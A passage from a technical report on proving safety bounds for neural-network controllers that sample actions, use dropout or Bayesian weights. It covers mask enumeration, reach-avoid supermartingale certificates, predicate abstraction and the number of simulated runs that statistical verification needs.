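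Replacing sampling with the mean action usually does not reduce performance. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) found that the mean action generally gave a higher return than sampling, which is unsurprising because SAC rewards randomness during training. *Exploiting the Sign of the Advantage Function to Learn Deterministic Policies* (2019) reports that evaluating PPO policies without sampling did not reduce their performance.

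The mean action is not always the best one, though. A policy trained with noise learns to perform well under that noise. For example, it may keep a larger distance from a hazard than a deterministic controller needs. Montenegro and colleagues prove that in some systems the deployed mean policy falls short of the best deterministic policy by at least 0.28 L√d σ, where L measures how sharply the return can change with the action. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) switched the noise off after training at several noise levels. On a simulated swimmer, an intermediate noise level produced the best-performing deterministic policy that met the cost limit. That cost was energy use, so the result provides little evidence about rare failures. None of these comparisons measured the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

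The choice of fixed action for the controller also matters. A Gaussian's mean and mode are the same, but a Beta distribution with α = 2 and β = 5 has its mean at 0.286 and its mode at 0.2. If α and β are both below 1, the distribution has a peak at each limit, and the mean lies between them, where the policy rarely samples actions. For a tanh policy, applying tanh to the Gaussian's mean gives the median action, which generally differs from the mean action.

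A configuration file may not reliably show whether a controller samples its actions. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026), a study of policies with 15 discrete actions, warns that evaluation software can be labelled deterministic while sampling at every step. It recommends checking the code for the rule that chooses actions. Anyone relying on a proof for the mean action should do the same.

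## Bounds for controllers that use dropout while running

A dropout mask contains one random bit for each neuron it can switch off, 0 for off and 1 for on. The network usually multiplies the output of a neuron that stays on by 1/(1 − p), where p is the dropout rate, so that the average signal stays the same. Of the 2ⁿ masks for n such neurons, one that drops k of them has probability

pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

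Each mask turns the network into an ordinary fixed network. Hausknecht and Wagener (2022), in *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, therefore write a dropout policy as a weighted sum over masks:

π(a|x) = Σₘ p(m) π(a|x, m)

If the network outputs the action directly, only finitely many actions are possible in each state, so a dropout controller, unlike most controllers with Gaussian weights, can have sure safety without rejecting any draws. (If the controller also samples its action from a Gaussian after drawing the mask, this advantage disappears.)

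This example reuses the unstable system x′ = 1.2x + u, where |x| is at most 0.5 at the start and states with |x| ≥ 1 are unsafe. The controller has 20 neurons with a dropout rate of 0.1, and each neuron that stays on adds −x/18 to the action. On average 18 stay on, which gives u = −x. This controller is not surely safe, because if four masks in a row each drop every neuron, x can grow from 0.5 to 1.04. The examples in this section are invented, and their figures are this report's own calculations.

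Now let a fixed term outside the neurons do part of the work:

u = −0.2x − 0.8x · j/18

where j is the number of neurons left on. Each step multiplies x by 1 − 0.8j/18, which lies between 0.11 and 1. So |x| never grows, and the system is surely safe for unlimited time under all 1,048,576 masks in any order.

Dropout is rare in reinforcement learning. Hausknecht and Wagener surveyed six open-source frameworks and found none that supported it. In an untrained network with four discrete actions and a dropout rate of 0.25, two random dropout masks gave different most likely actions in 51% of cases. Hausknecht and Wagener's published dropout layer is active only in training mode, so a verifier should check whether the deployed controller still uses dropout at all.

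### Covering every mask at once

Bound propagation can cover all masks if the range for each droppable neuron includes zero. If a ReLU neuron outputs between l and h before dropout, it outputs between 0 and h/(1 − p) afterwards. A safety proof based on these ranges holds for every possible draw of masks, whether the controller redraws its mask at every step or keeps the same one.

With one dropout layer, one output and a known state, this range has exact end points. The mask that keeps only the neurons with positive contributions produces the upper end, and the opposite mask produces the lower end. The range becomes too wide when it covers a whole region of states or when several outputs share a mask.

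Suppose the same 20 neurons drive both wheels of a robot with equal weights, and each neuron that stays on adds 1/18 to both speeds. A dropout mask can slow the robot down but can't make it turn, because both wheels always have the same speed. A verifier that bounds each speed separately finds only that each is between 0 and 1.11, so it has to allow for one wheel at full speed and the other at rest, which no mask can produce. If the weights for one wheel had the opposite sign, the shared mask would make the difference between the speeds vary twice as much as either speed.

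A zonotope avoids this loss. It is a shape built by adding vectors, each with its own scaling factor. Each neuron contributes one vector with a component for every output, and the neuron's dropout bit scales all the components together.

### Enumerating the likely masks

A verifier can also check only the most probable masks and count all others as failures. At a dropout rate of 0.1, a mask with k dropped neurons is nine times as likely as one with k + 1, so the verifier checks the masks with the fewest dropped neurons first.

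| Most neurons dropped | Masks | Probability covered | Covered in all of 50 redraws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1,351 | 0.867 | 0.0008 |
| 4 | 6,196 | 0.957 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 21,700 | 0.989 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 60,460 | 0.998 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 263,950 | 0.99994 | 0.997 |

If the controller keeps one mask for the whole run, each mask gives a fixed controller, which the standard tools can check. The third column is then the guarantee, provided that every mask on the list is safe. If a tool can't prove a mask safe, that mask's probability also counts as failure. The competition tools needed 0.6 to 4.1 seconds for the pendulum, so checking 21,700 masks at that rate would take between 4 and 25 hours.

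If the controller redraws its mask at every step, the m^N rule applies, and the guarantee for the same 21,700 masks falls from 98.9% to about 57% over 50 steps. The proof must also cover runs that switch between masks, which proving each mask safe on its own does not do. An invariant that the system cannot leave in one step under any mask on the list covers every sequence of those masks, and verifying it still takes only one check per mask.

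A mixed-integer solver can even do these checks together. Let z be a neuron's bit and h its output, which lies between 0 and H. The product y = zh then satisfies

0 ≤ y ≤ Hz  
h − H(1 − z) ≤ y ≤ h

These constraints are linear, and they are exact because z is 0 or 1. Adding a constraint that at most five bits are 0 lets one query cover all 21,700 masks. No published study appears to have tried this for a closed loop.

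The 57% figure depends on where the list ends and may be a poor measure of the controller's risk. In the first controller above, |x| cannot grow as long as at least four neurons stay on, and the probability that a mask leaves fewer than four on is 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁵. The failure probability over 50 redraws of the mask is therefore at most 4.2 × 10⁻¹³.

Keeping the mask is more dangerous here, even though its bound is lower, at 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the controller keeps a mask that leaves fewer than four neurons on, x goes from 0.5 past 1 within 22 steps. A controller that redraws can fail within 50 steps only if it draws at least four such masks, which has a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰.

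For very small networks, a verifier can account for these recoveries by adapting Bacci and Parker's finite model to use masks instead of actions. A mask has the same probability in every state, so the model needs no probability intervals or softmax bounds. But each polyhedron has one successor per mask, which means 32 successors for five neurons and more than a million for 20.

### Sampling masks

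Enumerating the masks soon becomes impossible: with 200 neurons and a dropout rate of 0.1, covering even half of the probability takes almost 10²⁷ masks. The number of masks depends on the number of random bits, not on the size of the network, so some designs are easier to enumerate. *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control* (Amini, Soleimany and colleagues, 2018) uses spatial dropout in a steering network. This switches off whole feature maps, which are groups of neurons that apply the same filter across an image, so a layer with thousands of neurons in 24 maps has only 24 random bits.

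Research on hardware faults has run into the same problem, because a neuron that crashes and outputs zero acts like a dropped one. A permanent fault corresponds to keeping the same dropout mask, and an intermittent fault to redrawing it. In *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) prove that computing the average output error over all crash patterns is NP-hard, even approximately. They instead use an approximation for wide networks in which neighboring neurons behave alike and at most about one neuron in a thousand crashes. Typical dropout rates are at least a hundred times higher, so the approximation cannot safely support a bound here.

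Sampling works for any number of neurons, but its guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. Suppose a verifier draws 459 masks at random and proves that each is safe when kept for a whole run. Then, with 99% confidence, a randomly drawn mask is safe with probability at least 0.99, because if that probability were lower, 459 safe masks in a row would occur less than 1% of the time.

If the controller redraws its dropout mask 50 times, the verifier needs a set of masks with probability 0.9998 to guarantee safety with probability 0.99 over the run. That takes about 22,900 sampled masks, all of which must pass the one-step check. The verifier must fix the invariant before drawing these masks, because adjusting it until they pass would invalidate the confidence level.

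If some masks fail, the verifier can estimate the safe share with the formula that Michelmore and colleagues use for their simulated car. For an error of at most θ with confidence 1 − γ, it requires more than

ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

samples. An error of 0.01 with 99% confidence takes 26,492 masks, more than the 21,700 that cover 98.9% of the probability with certainty. For 20 neurons and a kept mask, enumeration is therefore the better choice.

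### Formal results on dropout networks

The main formal result comes from Berrada and colleagues. Their duality method needs bounded layer outputs, which dropout provides without truncation. They bound the network's softmax output, averaged over all dropout masks, for every image within a small distance of a given one. They aim to guarantee that the network has low confidence in images unlike its training data.

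The measure of success is the guaranteed AUC, a lower limit on how often the network is less confident about a random unfamiliar image than about a random familiar one. For dropout networks, plain bound propagation guaranteed 0% in every test. The new method guaranteed 25.6% to 29.5% on color photographs and 3.1% to 29.8% on handwritten characters. This is progress, but these guarantees are all below the 50% that a detector would reach by giving every image the same score. Attacks on the photograph networks lowered the AUC only to between 60.9% and 67.4%, so the true values may be much higher than the guarantees. The photograph networks used dropout on a single layer of 128 neurons.

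Part of the looseness probably comes from the linear multipliers used in the dropout experiments, which take into account only the average weights and the ranges of the neurons' outputs. For the 20-neuron example, the average and range alone give a bound of 0.118 on the probability that fewer than four neurons stay on. An exponential multiplier would give 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, close to the true probability of 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁵. Berrada and colleagues use exponential multipliers only for fixed networks with random inputs.

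The paper gives formulas for using quadratic and exponential multipliers with dropout, but these assume that all weights vary independently. In ordinary dropout the weights are correlated, because dropping a neuron zeroes a whole column of the weight matrix. For a layer with several outputs, the formulas would need correcting before anyone could rely on the bounds. The published results are unaffected because they use linear multipliers, which don't depend on these correlations.

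If a closed-loop policy draws a new dropout mask at every step and then samples an action from the softmax, its action probabilities are exactly the averages that Berrada and colleagues bound. Their upper and lower bounds could therefore be used directly in an IMDP. The time for the last step of their calculation grows as 3ᵈ, where d is the number of actions, but they report that ten outputs take only milliseconds on a cluster.

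The later paper *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2024) approximates the whole output distribution of a random network, such as one with dropout, by a mixture of Gaussians. It proves an upper bound on the 2-Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one into the other.

Such a limit can give a safety bound if we allow a margin r around the unsafe actions. When the distance is at most ε, the probability of an unsafe action is at most the probability that an action drawn from the mixture falls within r of an unsafe one, plus (ε/r)². With ε = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the added term is 0.01 per step. But the result covers only a finite set of inputs, and a closed-loop proof needs bounds for whole regions of states.

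Neither study includes a system for the network to control. No published study, including those from 2025 and 2026, appears to have computed a sound bound for a closed loop with a dropout controller.

### Whether dropout gives a meaningful posterior

Gal and Ghahramani's interpretation of dropout as approximate Bayesian inference is controversial. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) object that a single trained weight vector determines every point to which the masks can assign probability. The user also sets the dropout rate by hand, so it need not reflect the data. In a test with ten weights, none of the 1,024 masks reproduced the true model, so the approximate posterior gave it a probability of zero. This last objection is weaker than it sounds, because a stored list of samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo would almost certainly miss the exact true model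 as well.

A more practical problem is that the spread of the outputs may not grow where data are missing. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) shows that the output variance is a convex function of the input when the network has one hidden layer and no dropout on the inputs. The variance therefore can't be higher in the middle of a gap in the data than at both edges.

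Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, found a similar failure with two hidden layers. They left a gap in the training data for a simple curve. Inside the gap, uncertainty grew for a Gaussian process and a BNN but stayed roughly constant for the dropout network. Combining dropout networks trained from different random starting points restored much of the expected shape. A verifier still has a finite list of cases to check for such an ensemble, with 2ⁿ masks for each network.

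Amini and colleagues report the opposite for their steering network. Its variance was highest on tight turns, where they had the least data. But tight turns also need larger steering commands, and dropout noise tends to grow with the signal. In the 20-neuron example, the standard deviation of the action is 0.075|x|, regardless of where the training data were.

As with other approximate posteriors, none of this invalidates a bound on the controller's behavior. But a bound of 98.9% does not mean that the data support the controller with 98.9% confidence. Lowering the dropout rate of the 20 neurons from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the probability of a mask outside the list of 21,700 from 1.1% to 3.4 × 10⁻⁸. If the listed masks are still safe after the change, the bound improves accordingly without any new data.

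## Bounds that combine controller randomness with environmental noise

Most real systems have environmental noise as well, so a random controller's next state depends on two random quantities. If π(du | x) is the policy's distribution over actions and μ(dv) the distribution of the noise, the next state lies in a set A with probability

P(A | x) = ∫∫ 1[f(x, u, v) ∈ A] π(du | x) μ(dv)

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For a BNN controller that redraws at every step, u is π_w(x) and the integral over actions becomes one over the posterior.

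Bounding the two sources separately wastes precision, because they seldom reach their extremes together. Take the unstable system of the earlier sections with noise added (an invented example, with this report's own figures here and below):

x′ = 1.2x + u + v, with u = −x + 0.2z

Here z is a standard Gaussian number, v is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, and both are drawn afresh at every step. Runs start with |x| at most 0.5, and states with |x| of 1 or more are unsafe. Substituting u gives x′ = 0.2x + 0.2z + v. Because z and v are independent, the variances of 0.2z and v add, so the total noise has standard deviation √(0.2² + 0.1²), or 0.224, and three standard deviations span ±0.67. Bounding the two terms separately at three standard deviations gives ±0.6 for 0.2z and ±0.3 for v, which add up to ±0.9.

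The proof fails with separate ranges because they allow a step from x = 0.5 to 1.0, which is unsafe. With the combined range, |x| never exceeds 0.84, so the proof succeeds. If the verifier widens each cutoff as far as the proof allows and counts any noise beyond it as failure, the probability of failure over 100 steps is at most 0.034 with the combined noise, compared with 0.79 when the two sources are cut off separately at the same number of standard deviations.

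The same shortcut works whenever the action and the noise enter linearly. If x′ = a(x) + B(x)u + v, and the action u and noise v are both Gaussian, the next state is Gaussian with covariance BΣ_uBᵀ + Σ_v, where Σ_u and Σ_v are the covariances of u and v. For other systems, a verifier can divide both sources of randomness into cells and bound the next state for each pair of cells. With 20 cells for each of two random variables, there are 400 pairs, and each additional variable multiplies the number of combinations by 20.

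### When the probabilities may be multiplied

The double integral multiplies the two distributions, which is correct if the controller's draw and the noise are independent given the current state. This is usually true of wind gusts, which don't depend on the software's random number generator. But if the controller reads x + e instead of x because of a sensor error e, its action distribution is π(du | x + e), so the integral over actions has to sit inside the integral over e. If the two sources were perfectly correlated, their standard deviations would add to 0.3, and the range of ±0.9 would be correct.

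Multiplying probabilities across steps also requires independent draws at each step. The recursion of Wicker and colleagues relies on this assumption when it applies the factor ηⁿ once per step. A gust that lasts for several steps violates the assumption, and the state then has to include the gust's current strength. Adding failure probabilities doesn't require independence, and the resulting bound is often only slightly looser. In the example, each source leaves its three-deviation range with probability 0.0027 per step. Over 100 steps, the probability that either source leaves its range at least once is at most 0.54 by addition and 0.42 by multiplication.

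When the weights are drawn once per run, only the environmental noise is resampled at every step, so we still average over the weights only once. Each weight vector w defines its own random process, and the controller's behavior is a mixture of these processes. Bounds for such mixtures are easiest to build from certificates.

### Reach-avoid supermartingales

Methods that divide the state space into a finite model accumulate error at every step, so they suit short horizons. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees*, instead look for a single function of the state that proves a reach-avoid probability over unlimited time. They call it a reach-avoid supermartingale. It is a continuous function V with four properties:

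- V(x) ≥ 0 everywhere.
- V(x) ≤ 1 in every initial state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- For some ε > 0, V falls by at least ε on average at each step, from every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

Their policy is deterministic, so the average in the last condition is over the noise alone. For a policy that samples its actions, the condition becomes

V(x) ≥ E_{u∼π(x), v∼μ}[ V(f(x, u, v)) ] + ε

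The proof is the same in both cases, because it uses only the distribution of the next state given the current one. We stop the run as soon as it enters the target or V reaches 1/(1 − p). Until then, V falls by at least ε per step on average and is never negative, so the expected number of steps is at most 1/ε and the run stops with probability 1. If P is the probability that it stops because V reached 1/(1 − p), then the average of V at the stop is at least P/(1 − p). This average is also at most 1, since V started at 1 or less and falls on average. Hence P ≤ 1 − p. No run can enter an unsafe state without V reaching 1/(1 − p), so the run reaches the target safely with probability at least p.

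In the example, let the target be |x| ≤ 0.3 and try V(x) = 4x². This is at most 1 at the start and at least 4 in the unsafe states, which corresponds to p = 0.75. The combined noise has variance 0.05, so

E[V(x′)] = 4(0.04x² + 0.05) = 0.16x² + 0.2

Outside the target, this is lower than V(x) by at least 0.145. The function therefore guarantees a reach-avoid probability of at least 0.75 and an average time to stop of at most seven steps. The true probability is above 0.9999. A steeper function, V(x) = exp(6(x² − 0.25)), also has the four properties and raises the lower bound on the probability to 0.989.

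The method cannot prove p = 1 when there are unsafe states, because 1/(1 − p) would be infinite. With no target and ε = 0, the conditions reduce to those of the stochastic barrier functions that Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas introduced in 2007.

### Training and checking the certificate

Žikelić and colleagues represent V and the policy as neural networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. They first train the policy with PPO, using a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in unsafe states. A learner then trains the two networks together on a loss that penalizes violations of the conditions at sampled states. It estimates the average over the noise by sampling the noise at random. The last layer of V cannot output negative numbers, so the first condition always holds.

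Sampled states prove nothing about the states between them, so a verifier checks a grid in which every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point x̃. At each relevant grid point, it requires

E_v[ V(f(x̃, π(x̃), v)) ] < V(x̃) − τK, with K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1)

where L_V, L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the system and the policy. The margin τK covers the largest possible change between a grid point and its surroundings. To bound the average, the verifier divides the noise into cells, as Badings and colleagues also do. It checks the initial and unsafe states cell by cell with bound propagation. Grid points that fail go into the training data, the grid gets finer, and the loop repeats.

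In the example, K is 27.2 for V(x) = 4x², so τ has to be below 0.0054. At this spacing, the grid needs about 190 points for one state variable and more than a billion for four. Many of these points are unnecessary, because the system's growth and the controller's correction nearly cancel, and a product of separate Lipschitz constants does not capture this.

In the experiments, the method proved reach-avoid probabilities of 93.3% for a linear system, 92.1% for a pendulum and 90.4% for collision avoidance, each with a three-hour limit. An earlier kind of certificate, trained only to prove that the system reaches the target and checked for safety afterwards, gave 83.4% for the linear system, 47.9% for the pendulum and no result for collision avoidance.

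A second experiment, more directly relevant to verification, used policies trained for only 20 rounds of PPO instead of 100. With the policy fixed, the method found no certificate for any of the three systems. When it could also adjust the policy, it proved bounds of 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. The results therefore support the method more for training certifiable controllers than for verifying finished ones.

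### Adding the controller's randomness to the check

The changes needed for a random controller depend on how it draws (the derivations here are this report's own).

For a policy that samples from a list of actions, the average becomes Σ_a π(x)(a) · E_v[V(f(x, a, v))], and the margin τK must account for how much the action probabilities change between grid points.

A Gaussian policy fits the original theorem if the network outputs the mean m and standard deviation s as its action, z is treated as noise alongside v, and the system computes m + sz. The verifier can ignore the tails of z with little effect because V can be capped at 1/(1 − p) without affecting the proof. If the ignored values have total probability r, they contribute at most r/(1 − p) to the average of V, which is 0.0001 for r = 10⁻⁶ and p = 0.99. This amount does not grow with the length of the run, unlike the error from cutting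 off the tails in a step-by-step proof.

BNN controllers that redraw their weights at every step are harder to verify because the verifier has to average over hundreds of weights. It would use weight boxes and assign the value 1/(1 − p) to all draws outside them. If those draws have mass r, they again add r/(1 − p) to the average. V is at most 1 in the initial states and has to fall from there, so unless every run starts in the target, r/(1 − p) must be below 1 and the certified probability p must be lower than the mass of the boxes. Even so, boxes with a mass of 0.95 could in principle support a bound near 0.95 for a whole run, whereas the m^N rule gives 0.006 over 100 steps.

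### Certificates for one draw per run

A certificate that averages over weights redrawn at each step can be wrong for a controller that draws its weights once and keeps them. Suppose the controller is u = −wx without action noise, and w comes from a stored list in which 70% of the entries are 1 and 30% are −0.3. Each step multiplies x by 0.2 if w = 1 or by 1.5 if w = −0.3, then adds v. If w is redrawn at each step, V(x) = 4x² satisfies all four conditions, which proves a reach-avoid probability of at least 0.75. The true probability from x = 0.5 is about 0.92. If the controller keeps its first draw, almost all of the 30% of runs with w = −0.3 fail, so the true probability is 0.70, which is below the certified 0.75.

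A valid approach is to find a certificate V_j for each weight box B_j, with the average over the noise falling for every w in the box. If V_j proves the probability p_j, the mixture has a reach-avoid probability of at least

Σ_j mass(B_j) · p_j

In the example, a steep certificate for w = 1 proves a probability very close to 1, and no certificate is possible for w = −0.3. The bound is therefore 0.70, which matches the true value. Each V_j also remains valid if the weights change during the run, as long as they stay in the box.

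One function V(x, w) could replace the separate certificates, with the weights treated as a part of the state that never changes. The stopping argument then requires the starting value to be at most 1 only on average over the posterior, not for each w. Weights that cannot be certified can have the value 1/(1 − p) everywhere. In the example they contribute 0.3/(1 − p) to the average, which again limits p to 0.70. However, a network for V would need all the controller's weights as inputs, and a grid over them is infeasible, so the verifier would have to use bound propagation on weight boxes. No published study appears to have tried either version for a BNN controller.

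### Making high probabilities provable

As mentioned earlier, Badings and colleagues, whose 2024 preprint appeared at the verification conference CAV in 2025, train the logarithm of V, because its smaller range allows a coarser grid when p is close to 1. With V now standing for the logarithm, the decrease condition becomes

log E_v[ exp(V(x′)) ] ≤ V(x) − ε

By Jensen's inequality, the left-hand side is at least E_v[V(x′)], so this condition is harder to satisfy than an ordinary decrease in the new V. (The paper has "easier", which is evidently a mistake.) The benefit of the smaller range outweighs this added difficulty.

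Badings and colleagues' second improvement is a tighter bound on the Lipschitz constant. The usual method multiplies one constant per layer, each measuring the most that layer can stretch any input. They instead weight each neuron by its effect on later layers and use the fact that ReLU is the average of the identity and the absolute value. For a small network in the paper, the bound falls from 10 to 4, which is the exact value (own calculation). The verifier also refines its grid only where a check fails.

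The table gives average running times in seconds over ten training runs. The baseline is the paper's own implementation of the earlier method, and a dash means that at least three of the ten runs exceeded 30 minutes.

| System and probability | Both improvements | Logarithm only | Lipschitz only | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, 0.8 | 47 | 54 | 45 | 88 |
| Linear, 0.999 | 50 | 52 | 180 | 699 |
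| Linear, 0.999999 | 42 | 51 | – | – |
| Pendulum, 0.8 | 77 | 226 | 108 | 721 |
| Pendulum, 0.999999 | 137 | 218 | – | – |
| Collision, 0.8 | 69 | 107 | 117 | 252 |
| Collision, 0.999999 | 137 | 227 | – | – |
| Triple integrator, 0.999999 | 454 | 1,197 | – | – |

At a probability of 0.8, the method is 2 to 9 times faster than the baseline. For the linear system at 0.999, it is 14 times faster, and the baseline proves nothing at higher probabilities. The logarithm makes it possible to prove high probabilities, while the better Lipschitz constants mainly save time. Two of the systems, the triple integrator and a planar robot, have three state variables. For the robot, the method proved 0.9999 in 400 seconds but not 0.999999, despite the text's mention of verifying the highest probabilities.

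Both improvements would also help with a random controller, since neither depends on where the noise comes from. But high probabilities matter less for a BNN, because the mass of the weight boxes limits p.

Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025) extend certificates to continuous-time systems in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) builds on their result to train a controller and its certificate together, and the controller is again deterministic. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) lets the certificate change from step to step, and *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2026) covers systems whose state is reset at each contact.

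*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a certificate more broadly, as any function that never exceeds the policy's true reach-avoid probability. This definition would suit a policy that samples its actions. But the paper aims to learn such functions in environments without known equations, and a learned function is a proved bound only once someone has checked its conditions in every state.

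### Predicate abstraction for discrete systems

Lipschitz constants don't help with systems that have discrete states, such as a sliding puzzle. Vinzent and colleagues verify policies for such systems, where every state variable is a bounded integer. The policy is deterministic, but its actions have random effects. For example, a block may fall onto the table, or a truck carrying several packages may drop one. An action can also have several possible effects without known probabilities, in which case an adversary picks the worst. The method bounds the highest probability, over all permitted starting states and all adversaries, of reaching an unsafe state in any number of steps.

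The method groups states that satisfy the same predicates, which are linear conditions such as x + y ≤ 1. A group has a transition if at least one of its states has that transition and the policy chooses the corresponding action in that state. A solver for neural networks checks whether such a state exists. Because the grouped model includes everything the real system can do, its worst failure probability is an upper bound on the real system's.

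At first the only predicate separates safe from unsafe states, so the bound is usually far too high. The method then examines the model's worst case. It collects paths to unsafe states, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds the limit to be proved. Then it looks for reasons why the real system could not follow them:

- A path may require a move that the system does not permit.
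- A path may require an action that the policy would not choose.
- The paths may be possible only from different starting states.

The last problem arises only with probabilities. Suppose two paths each have probability 0.3, but one starts only from state 1 and the other only from state 2. If both states are in the same group, the model adds the two probabilities to get 0.6, although no single starting state gives more than 0.3. Adding a predicate that separates the two states removes the error. Vinzent and colleagues check for this problem first in the system alone and then in the system under the policy, which takes longer. If the paths pass every check, their total probability is a lower bound on the true risk. The number of states is finite, so the refinement always ends in principle.

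In 16 of 32 test cases, the method narrowed the risk to an interval at most 0.05 wide within 12 hours. For one policy stacking four blocks, it took about two hours to prove that the worst-case risk lies between 0.17 and 0.19. Ten of the 16 intervals start at 0.95 or higher, so these policies almost certainly fail in the worst case. In ten unfinished cases, the interval was still 0.1 to 1, which is too wide to be informative. General-purpose probabilistic model checkers solved only one case. The lowest upper bound the method proved for any policy was 0.19, so the tests don't show how it performs on safe controllers.

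### Treating noise as a distribution or as a worst case

The adversary in this model stands for uncertainty without known probabilities. Environmental noise often belongs in that category, because its distribution is at best an estimate. A controller's distribution is known exactly, since the designer's software does the sampling. A verifier can therefore treat the noise as a worst case and average over the controller's actions:

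V(x) ≥ max_{d∈D} E_{u∼π(x)}[ V(f(x, u, d)) ] + ε

where D is the set of possible disturbances. The order of the maximum and the average matters. Here the disturbance cannot react to the action drawn in the same step. If it could, the maximum would have to go inside the average.

If v in the running example is replaced by an arbitrary gust d of at most 0.12 in either direction, the certificate still proves 0.75, provided d cannot depend on the drawn error. At x = 0.3, V(x) = 4x² is 0.36, and the worst such gust brings its average at the next step down to 0.29. If d always pushed in the direction of the drawn error, that average would rise to 0.39 and the certificate would fail.

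Treating the controller's randomness as a worst case is far more conservative. An adversary who controls the action noise within three standard deviations (±0.6) can hold x at 0.75 forever, so no certificate could prove that the system reaches the target, although in practice it does so within a few steps.

A worst-case treatment is natural for camera images. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the camera with a small network that generates the image from the state and physical conditions such as lighting. Despite the title, the proof uses no probabilities. Each condition ranges over an interval, and the system has to be safe for every combination. In training, the conditions stay fixed within each run, but the proof allows them to change at every step, so it covers both constant and flickering light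 but is somewhat looser.

They tested the approach on a car that brakes for an obstacle, dividing the initial distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With an existing generator of grayscale images, their procedure took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor to prove 6,536 cells safe and find a crash in each of the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 3,868 cells undecided. With their own model and color images, they proved 4,677 cells safe and found crashes in 3,498. Nearly all of the remaining 1,825 had not yet been analyzed.

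One sampled crash is enough to mark a cell unsafe, however rare the conditions that caused it. A worst-case result could therefore greatly overstate the true risk, but the effect here is small. At full braking the car decelerates at 7.93 m/s², so in about 32% of the initial set it cannot stop in time whatever the controller does (own calculation, counting distance zero as a crash). That leaves only about 3% of the cells where calculating a probability might give a more favorable result.

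### Combinations without a published method

Verification that combines controller randomness with environmental noise is already solved for systems with finitely many states. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* allows both random transitions and sampled actions, and computes the exact probability of moving from s to s′ as Σ_a π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a). The table shows which proved bounds exist for neural controllers in a closed loop. "None" means no published method appears to have produced such a bound.

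| Controller | Without environmental noise | With random environmental noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deterministic | standard tools | Žikelić and colleagues; Badings and colleagues; Vinzent and colleagues |
| Samples from a list, finitely many states | model checking | model checking |
| Samples from a list, continuous states | Bacci and Parker; Yang and colleagues | none |
| Unaltered Gaussian policy | none | none |
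| Dropout | none | none |
| BNN, redrawn or kept | Lechner and colleagues; Zeng and colleagues | none |

Most of these cases pose no mathematical obstacle. The recursion of Wicker and colleagues, for example, needs only the substitution described earlier to cover a BNN controller that redraws its weights at every step. The gap looks easiest to close for policies that sample from a short list of actions. Bacci and Parker's finite model would need one successor for each pair of action and noise cell, and the bounds on its probability would be the bounds on the action's probability multiplied by the known probability of the cell. With three actions and ten noise cells, each polyhedron would have 30 successors instead of three, so the horizon would have to be even shorter.

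## Estimates from simulated runs of Bayesian controllers

Where no proof method exists, a designer can still run the closed loop many times in a simulator and count the safe runs. This approach, statistical verification, gives an estimate whose error bound holds only with a stated confidence, because an unlucky set of runs can mislead. In return, it works for networks of any size and for controllers that steer from camera images, which none of the closed-loop proofs for random controllers covers. (The invented examples in this section and the figures marked "own calculation" are this report's own.)

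### How many runs an estimate takes

Let p be the true probability of a safe run and p̂ the share of safe runs among n independent ones. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that p̂ is too high by θ or more is at most e^(−2nθ²), and the same limit applies to the chance that it is too low. If the two together may be at most γ, this gives the formula used earlier for dropout masks:

n ≥ ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

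For an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, the number of runs needed is ln(40)/0.005, or 738 when rounded up (own calculation). More weights, state variables or time steps make each run slower but don't change how many runs are needed.

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the binomial distribution directly. For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, it needs at most 9,701 runs, compared with 18,445 for Hoeffding's inequality. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the Clopper–Pearson interval always lies inside the Hoeffding interval, so there is little reason to use the Hoeffding interval except that its sample size is easier to calculate.

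A common mistake is to check the interval after every run and stop as soon as it is narrow enough. Budde and colleagues point out that this breaks the guarantee, and they found a sound method in only two of the ten tools that work towards a target error. In an extreme case, a tester restarts the count after each failure until 59 runs in a row are safe. Almost any controller will eventually pass this way, whereas 59 safe runs in a test of planned length show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%.

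The formula is impractical for rare failures, since estimating a failure rate to within one in a million would take 1.8 trillion runs. A better approach is to look for a long series of runs without any failure, as in the earlier test of 459 dropout masks. If the failure rate is q or more, n runs are all safe with probability at most (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/q, so showing a failure rate below one in a million at 95% confidence takes about three million runs without a failure. A test planned to allow one failure takes about 4.7 million runs (own calculations).

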